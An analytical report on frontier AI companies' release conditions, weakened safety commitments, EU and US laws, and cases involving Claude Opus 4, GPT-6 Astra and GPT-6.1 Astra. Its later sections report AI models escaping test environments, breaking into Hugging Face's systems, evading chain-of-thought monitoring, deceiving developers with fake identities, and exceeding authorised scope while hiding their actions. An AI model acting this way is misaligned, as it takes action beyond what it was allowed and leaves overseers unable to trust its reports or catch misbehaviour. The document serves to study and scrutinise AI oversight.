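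None of the later versions restored the unilateral pause. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This permits a pause but sets no condition that would require one. Anthropic described this and a clearer definition of its AI research threshold as minor updates, and said it had also made smaller edits "for style and clarity". Zhu found five changes to commitments in version 3.1, four of which weakened them. In this case, though, Anthropic had also published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, so readers could find all five.

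Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of Anthropic's board, new powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. These powers could expose a weak report, but they do not include a veto over a release. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4, in July, revised the threshold for automated AI research.

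### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The latest Google DeepMind framework in Zhu's list is version 3.1, from April 2026. Zhu notes that the previous version, from September 2025, replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which made it harder to tell which internal body must approve a safety case. The company also changed a commitment to update safety cases after further adversarial testing to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". A new provision allowed it to consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models when deciding on deployment. As Zhu describes it, the provision had no equivalent of OpenAI's public acknowledgement.

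Version 3.1 went in the other direction. Of the existing commitments that it changed, it strengthened ten and weakened six.

Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The requirements changed less than the labels. The earlier text already called for measures to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new text forbids external deployment unless Meta has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Zhu classes this as a mixed change because it weakens the consequence of a high rating but requires better evidence. The new rule could be a reasonable release condition if Meta specified how strong the evidence must be.

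In its June 2026 framework, xAI replaced the numeric limit on dishonesty with the overall judgement described earlier. Zhu counts 44 important changes in that revision, 24 of which weakened or removed a commitment. xAI published no account of these changes or of those in its three earlier revisions.

None of these five companies now attaches a number to its general standard for release.

### How the frameworks score

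Comparing companies systematically requires more detail than the four questions provide. Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement.

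Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%.

The study treats a commitment to halt when protection falls short as essential to a framework. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. "May consider" is near the bottom of Zhu's scale. Independent checks were also scarce. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

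The overall score can mislead readers interested in release conditions because it is a weighted average. Good marks for reporting or risk identification can make up for the lack of a promise to halt. The score for halting, read with the quotations behind it, is more useful than the total. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, that some scores required subjective judgement, and that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

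The scores are out of date for at least six of the twelve companies, which have replaced their frameworks since the study appeared in December 2025. Anthropic's score, the highest, is for an earlier policy that still contained the promise to pause training.

### Measuring silent changes

To measure how much a reader would learn about such revisions from the companies' own accounts, Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as important if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether the company's changelog, announcement or other account identified the change.

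Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, which together contained 392 important changes. In these accounts, they clearly identified 36% of the changes, including the direction of each. For another 34%, they named the general topic without saying what had changed. They did not mention the remaining 30%. Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two groups, so it includes many changes that companies had at least hinted at.

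The study's examples show how much can depend on a few words:

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause or delay if safeguards fall behind | Act promptly to reduce interim risk | Did not mention it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep enabling outside research and government access for testing | Use outside evaluators at OpenAI's discretion | Did not mention it |
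| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold: AI progress much faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x" | Threshold: AI progress much faster than "historical rates" | Described its thresholds as "sharpened" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it with sufficient mitigations | Stated the change |
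| xAI, 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | Overall judgement | Published no account |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, weakening accounts for just under half of all important changes, so it would be wrong to say that three-quarters of all changes made the frameworks weaker. The 75% figure still matters, because a new promise to publish a report can't make up for a lost promise to pause.

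Companies also seem to have been less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the stricter measure, 70% of weakening changes were silent, compared with 52% of strengthening ones. When only changes that the company never mentioned count as silent, the figures are 33% and 30%, so companies apparently mentioned both kinds about equally often but were vaguer about the weakening ones. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide them, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

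The exact percentages depend on difficult judgements, and Zhu was the only human who made them. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Their codings matched closely on which changes were important and in which direction they went. They matched less well on whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it, and on a sample of 50 changes the agreement with Zhu's final coding fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Replacing the coder moved the rate of silent changes in that sample from 58% to 52% or 55%, so the broad finding holds. It would still be better for people to repeat the work, particularly as Anthropic's own policies make up a large share of the data.

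A longer explanation did not help readers much. Accounts that listed more changes tended to leave fewer unmentioned, although eight revisions are too few to establish this. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. A redline would make the edits easy to find, but readers would still have to work out their effect. In the redlined revision that Zhu examined, Anthropic did not publicly state whether two of the five changes made its commitments stronger or weaker.

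Even a good changelog is hard to trust without the older texts. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for regulators, and the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so readers could not check the changes it reported.

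## Making the conditions legally binding

Some companies now write separate frameworks for regulators because governments have begun to require them. A company that breaks a voluntary condition risks its reputation, and if the condition is legally binding, a government may also be able to fine the company or make it withdraw the model. How much protection this adds depends on who can change the threshold and what the law requires when a model fails to meet it.

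### Four kinds of duty

A law can bind a developer to a release condition in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Duty | Who can change the number | After a failed test | Status in the EU, California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish your criteria | The developer | The developer may release the model if it is honest about the result | Included in the California and New York laws |
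| Follow your published criteria | The developer, by amending them | Release breaks the rule unless the developer amends it first | California; New York from 2027; signatories of the EU Code, with added duties |
| Meet a regulator's criteria | The regulator | Release is illegal, but the regulator has to notice and act | Proposed |
| Obtain a licence before release | The regulator | The model stays off the market until the regulator approves it | Proposed |

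Larkfield's failed permissions test shows the difference between having to publish release criteria and having to follow them. The upper bound on the model's failure rate is 2.9%, above the company's limit of 1%, and the chief executive wants to release the model anyway. If Larkfield only has to publish its criteria, it can release the model the next day. If it has to follow them, it can't waive the 1% limit to release the model, but the board can still renegotiate the limit and raise it to 3%.

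If a regulator set the limit, the board couldn't change it. But Larkfield would still judge for itself whether the model had passed, and a busy regulator might not check. If Larkfield needed a licence to release the model, a busy regulator would delay the release instead of missing a violation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model, or have it recalled. The Act sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever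 is higher.

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides some of the missing detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the Act in some other way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

A developer that signs must write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the current model's abilities. It must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge risk and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model or users may get around the safeguards.

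The Code then says that signatories "will only proceed" if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This applies to each risk separately as well as to the overall risk, so a very low risk of cyberattacks can't make up for an unacceptable risk of biological weapons. In that respect the Code follows the all-must-pass rule. After a failure, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the start. A restricted release is allowed only if the restrictions reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

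The Code is less demanding about numbers. It requires measurable tiers of how dangerous the model is, but the framework needs only "a high-level description" of the safeguards the developer would put in place at each tier. Estimates of risk can be words such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore stay vague about how well its safeguards have to work.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows how precise a tier can be. A model reaches the template's example tier for cyberattacks when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR adds that the Code doesn't prescribe this tier and that the listed safeguards may not be sufficient for it.

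Signatories may also change their own criteria. They must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, the full new text within five business days of confirming it. The Code doesn't forbid changing the criteria after the test results are in, but the AI Office would see the change.

If Larkfield raised its limit to 3%, it would have to justify the new limit in its framework and keep the framework "state-of-the-art". It would also have to explain, in a report for the AI Office, why the remaining risk was acceptable. The Commission could reject the explanation and take action. The Code is therefore stronger than a rule that only requires developers to follow their own criteria, although the developer still proposes the standard.

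This only works if the AI Office has enough expert staff to challenge a developer's reasoning. The independent experts who led the drafting warned about this in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected the systemic-risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but still wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

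### California

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models that have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

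The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deciding to deploy a model. The law doesn't require a numeric floor or even a promise to hold back a model that fails. A framework under which the chief executive considers all the evidence and then decides could probably satisfy the law.

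If a framework does contain a limit, the company has to follow it. Each violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act gives no official the power to stop a release.

A company can amend its framework without anyone's approval. After a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't set a standard for the justification or specify which version applies before publication. If the new version applies immediately, Larkfield could raise its limit, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

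Larkfield must still publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day of release. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it followed its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on severe risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. Their reports matter because outsiders rarely know whether a company followed its own procedures.

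A weakness of this kind of law is that it makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If Larkfield publishes a 1% limit, the attorney general can compare it with the test result, but a violation is much harder to prove if Larkfield promises only to use good judgement. A cautious company lawyer would therefore recommend removing the number. Some developers, most clearly xAI, have moved towards overall judgement since 2025, but there's no direct evidence that the law was the reason.

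In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. It also complains that SB 53 is hard to update. From 2027, a state department will review some of the law's definitions each year but can only recommend changes.

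### New York

New York's legislature initially passed a stronger law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which might have kept a model off the market.

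The ban set no numerical threshold, but a developer couldn't have escaped it by rewriting its own policy, because a court would have decided what was unreasonable. The bill also required companies to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

This version never took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after an agreement to amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the amendments replaced much of the text with California's.

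Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Industry groups had objected too. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use and that companies would probably withhold advanced models from New York.

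The complaint that the ban was too vague was fair, because a developer can't know before a trial what a court will call unreasonable. But the amendments removed the ban instead of making it specific. A regulator could have answered the complaint by setting numeric limits for the main risks.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must follow their own frameworks and may amend them on the same terms as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The section on violations no longer mentions injunctions.

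The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office can write rules to implement the law. The act's examples of such rules concern reporting and publication, so it's unclear whether the office could set minimum safety standards. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, not test results.

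| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Duty after a failure | Code signatories may not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Whatever the developer's framework says | Whatever the developer's framework says |
| May the developer amend its criteria? | Yes, with reasons; the AI Office gets the full text within five business days | Yes; must publish the change and reasons within 30 days | Yes; must publish the change and reasons within 30 days |
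| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office |

California's definition of catastrophic risk may spread further. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted in July, uses much the same definition but adds cyber weapons.

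### One company's translation

OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, for both California and Europe. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, and a public summary of a fuller framework in Europe. A different OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in each place, and the Irish company's board oversees the European duties.

OpenAI has turned the legal requirements into company policy. For the Code's measurable tiers, it defines three levels of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. For the required safety margin, it gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule this out. For the duty not to proceed, it promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, though neither law required it to put that risk into numbers.

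The public document seems to fall short of the Code in one respect, because it has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release. OpenAI may be right to prefer monitoring, but the Code lets a developer replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside its list of four, and manipulation is on the list. The full version may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially.

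### The Midas Project's complaint

The missing or provisional tiers soon led to a dispute. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint relies on the duty to follow a published framework. OpenAI's framework describes risk tiers for its models, but the company had not published a tier for any major model released since the framework appeared in May. Those models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

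OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. This gap was awkward for OpenAI because it had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a closed test environment.

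The wording of the Governance Framework gives OpenAI some defence. In it, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it doesn't explicitly promise to publish each model's tier. But OpenAI also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 separately requires a summary of such assessments by the day of release.

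If OpenAI assessed loss of control under this framework, it should have published a summary. If it made no such assessment, it will have trouble showing that it followed the framework. The complaint therefore looks plausible, though a court might accept other parts of OpenAI's published safety reports as a sufficient summary.

Forlini mentions no action by California's attorney general, and the Midas Project can't sue for the penalty. If a court found three violations, it could impose at most $3 million under the act, and the models could stay on the market.

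The complaint also concerns missing evidence, not a result below a required minimum. A strict release condition would have blocked Astra until someone completed the assessment. Under SB 53, OpenAI could prevent further complaints either by publishing its tiers or by deleting them from the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said of the law's approach, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

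### Proposals for a licence

A licensing law would take that choice away from the developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building one in four phases, each starting from a duty to share information:

1. Developers tell the government before they start a very large training run. Later they submit a safety case for the run, and eventually they may need approval to begin.
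2. They describe how they protect the model's weights from theft. The government gradually turns this into binding security standards.
3. They report large data centres and training runs. Auditors then check for secret runs, at first through anonymised usage reports and later through inspections.
4. They share their safety test results. Independent testers take over some of the work, and a regulator finally decides whether to authorise each high-risk model.

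Belfield calls the last phase "release gate regulation". If the tests don't show that a model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce the system by denying non-participating developers the large concentrations of advanced chips they need. The regulator would control the minimum standard, but Belfield doesn't say what score a model would need.

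The phases make the plan easier to start, because a regulator can learn from reports before it has to approve anything. They also make it easy to stop halfway. California and New York already require companies to share summaries of their tests, but neither has given a regulator the power to refuse a release based on them.

Approval before training, which Belfield's first phase might eventually require, would apply earlier than a release licence. That could prevent harm from a model that is dangerous inside the company or is stolen before release. But the government would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model, relying on forecasts and tests of earlier models.

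Other proposals are worded as bans but require less than a licence would. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would prohibit deployment unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million per day. The programme would give the government its own evidence about a model, but a developer could meet this condition without passing the tests.

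### Objections and replies

Licensing could lead to regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals. A leading developer could benefit from a law that slows its competitors. But developers that won't promise to pause alone can argue that their rivals might not pause, and a law that binds all of them would weaken that excuse.

To avoid burdening smaller companies, Belfield proposes regulating only the largest training runs, which would limit the rules to perhaps five or ten companies. SB 53's revenue threshold has a similar effect. But large companies could still influence the regulator, particularly if only their employees understand the tests, so the regulator needs its own experts. The chairs of the EU Code cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited from leading laboratories by paying well above normal government salaries.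 Such recruits make the regulator less dependent on companies for expertise, although some may hope to return to the industry.

A more basic problem is that the tests may be too weak to support a licence. If a regulator approved Larkfield's agent after testing it only on hour-long tasks, it would know no more than Larkfield does about day-long use, and official approval might make customers less careful. Belfield proposes developing better tests and running them during training as well as afterwards. A regulator can also demand evidence that a company has little reason to gather. Until the tests improve, a regulator with weak evidence should approve only a narrower use or refuse the licence, which increases the harm from delay.

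Belfield expects that burden to be modest because each company would carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. But OpenAI alone made three major releases between June and September 2026, counting the preview, and a regulator that took three months over each would soon have a backlog. It could reduce the backlog by reusing evidence that is still valid, as the European Commission's Code already lets companies do in their own assessments. A legal deadline for decisions would also help, as long as missing it didn't count as approval.

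Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. A country can require a licence for every model sold there, including foreign ones, so local companies needn't be at a disadvantage in their home market. But it can't stop a developer abroad from building a more dangerous model, and a strict country might lose influence over the technology if its own companies fall behind.

Belfield proposes an international agency to check national rules, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose rules the agency has certified. This could work while frontier models need huge numbers of scarce chips. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that, and that building such institutions could take decades. A national licence would have to operate without these institutions for years, and whenever a foreign rival released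 a stronger model, the regulator would face the same pressure to lower its minimum standards that company boards face now.

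## What AI companies did when a release was in doubt

Since May 2025, at least three cases have become public in which an AI company had reason to doubt that a model it wanted to release met the company's own standards. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra, added safeguards and then released the model. Later the same month, it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The cases can be compared by what condition existed beforehand, whether it was public and included a number, what result threatened the release, who decided, and whether the company changed the model or the condition.

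### Claude Opus 4 and the security standard

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (the third of its AI Safety Levels) for any model that could give people with basic technical training serious help with weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 included safeguards against users who try to misuse the model and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. The security standard required Anthropic to be well protected against most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees, but not against a government that targeted it specifically. The standard was public but set no measurable threshold, such as how long a skilled team must try and fail to steal the weights.

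Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the dangerous ability, so it decided to apply ASL-3 as a precaution. It therefore had to meet the ASL-3 security standard around the time it wanted to release the model.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy changed which employees the standard covered. Anthropic still had to guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It no longer had to guard against "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, or against insiders whom a government has compromised. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

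Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that theft of the weights was a small part of the risk of amateurs getting help with weapons. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and the company argued that the main risks from those models didn't depend on theft.

Critics doubted both arguments, especially the second. Stolen weights can spread from the original thief to amateurs, and a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The exclusion might also weaken protection against outsiders the standard still covered, because a criminal gang that takes over an engineer's account gets that engineer's access. How much weaker the standard became depends largely on how many employees had access to those systems or could request it, and Anthropic did not publish that number.

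The critics also objected to the timing, which Anthropic didn't explain. A late change can be reasonable, because a company that writes a standard a year or more ahead has to guess how dangerous a future model will be. Once the model exists, the company may understand the danger much better, and sometimes it will rightly conclude that the standard was too strict. But a biased company would also lower its standard just before a release, and outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart. Publishing a standard early lets people object to it before a release depends on it, and in this case they had eight days to do so.

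Anthropic listed the change and its reasons, which is how critics found it so quickly. The reasons were arguments about which thefts matter, and the company could have made them when it first wrote the standard, so the change is hard to defend as an evidence-based revision. It was a renegotiation if Anthropic would have missed the old standard, but the company has not said whether it would have. Missing it might not have stopped the release anyway, because the policy already allowed temporary measures.

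Anthropic made these decisions internally. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy judged whether the safeguards were good enough. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### GPT-6 Astra: what OpenAI paused

Two public rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, neither with a numerical threshold, mattered for GPT-6 Astra. The first required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the second banned release until those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk.

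On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to the night before. A model can reach this level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

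OpenAI was already dealing with a related incident in which agents taking one of its hacking tests, ExploitGym, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that OpenAI's closed test environments could fail to contain its models.

After the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored these uses. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. From 7 August, it also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules.

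It is unclear how much the framework influenced OpenAI's decision to pause training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. The company might have paused without any framework, since many companies would do so if their software had broken into someone else's computers.

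The pause was also partial, since OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it met the new security rules. A strict reader could object that the framework required a halt to all further development. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical on 7 August, and that it announced stronger safeguards the same day, which was all the framework required before work could resume. Because the framework doesn't specify how detailed or strong those safeguards must be, it is hard to tell what would have broken the rule.

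The slowdown was still costly. OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also slowed down while its main rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough. It also reported that both companies were preparing to go public. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not invoke the clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

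But OpenAI never presented the release itself as in doubt. Three days after the first disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model. OpenAI had not yet finished building the safeguards, let alone testing them.

### The Critical rating and the release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts also tested it against a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It released the model two days later.

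The safeguards covered both hostile users and the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and to be stricter with accounts that looked risky. It encrypted saved copies of the model and required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers, so the system can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

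OpenAI made Astra generally available but restricted its advanced cyber features because of concerns about hacking, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. A small group of testers received those features first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at first than it wanted in the long run, and planned to adjust them. It set no public condition for relaxing them, although safeguards that were strong enough at release may be too weak after several adjustments.

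Most of the published safety results improved on those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned hacking task | 56% of tests | No attempts |
| Resisted hostile instructions hidden in outside material | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Drew a flag for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

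The second result is a larger improvement than it looks, because the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The first is harder to interpret. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, which it had already worked to prevent from happening again. Even after 100 such tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports test results. The new version explained more clearly which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone judging the release needed both points on 3 September.

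One important result was worse for Astra than for its predecessor. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over this reasoning and was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which the model was asked to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall.

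That reply has some force, because a model that misbehaves less often gives a monitor less to catch. But if the model has also become better at hiding misbehaviour, a fall in the number of flags is weaker evidence that it misbehaves less. The blog post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

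OpenAI's framework sets no minimum for monitoring, so the company could weigh the decline against the other results. Under a rule that required the model to pass every test, the decline might have blocked the release. Larkfield, for example, could add a fifth requirement that its monitors catch at least 95% of violations when testers tell the model to hide them.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave another reason for caution on 28 September, when it reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jasper Jackson described the findings in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (*Transformer* newsletter, 2026). The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to apply to real use. The head of the institute's alignment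 testing team still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

The institute's results show how much the verdict depended on which tests OpenAI chose, and the framework left that choice to the company. They don't directly contradict OpenAI's results, because a model can respect an explicit ban more often than its predecessor and still do more harm when nobody has banned a particular action.

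OpenAI changed Astra and the controls around it, and released the model under its existing framework, although it had announced plans to rewrite that framework. That compares well with Anthropic's change in 2025. Still, a company has less need to rewrite a condition that only requires it to judge its own safeguards sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar it missed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. The day before the conference, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

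*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported its actions honestly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services in ways its task didn't call for, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

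The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its permissions but reports this accurately, its user can often undo the damage and tighten the permissions. If it also hides what it did, the user may not learn of the problem until much later.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the bar or given it a number. The Preparedness Framework contains no minimum score for either behaviour. The system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions "blocking" alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely, so the company had some internal rule that could stop a model. OpenAI did not publish a passing score for those tests, and it is unclear whether they included the two that GPT-6.1 did badly on. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant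 by staying within scope and authorisation.

Jain's comparison with the earlier model suggests a rule that a new model must do no worse than the last one, but some declines happen by chance. If two equally safe models take two independent tests, the newer one will score lower on both about a quarter of the time. With twenty tests, it will score lower on about ten. Jain evidently considered the decline serious, but outsiders can't check that judgement without the scores, the number of test items and the permitted margin. As the complexity researcher Andrea Baronchelli noted in the same collection of reactions, the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

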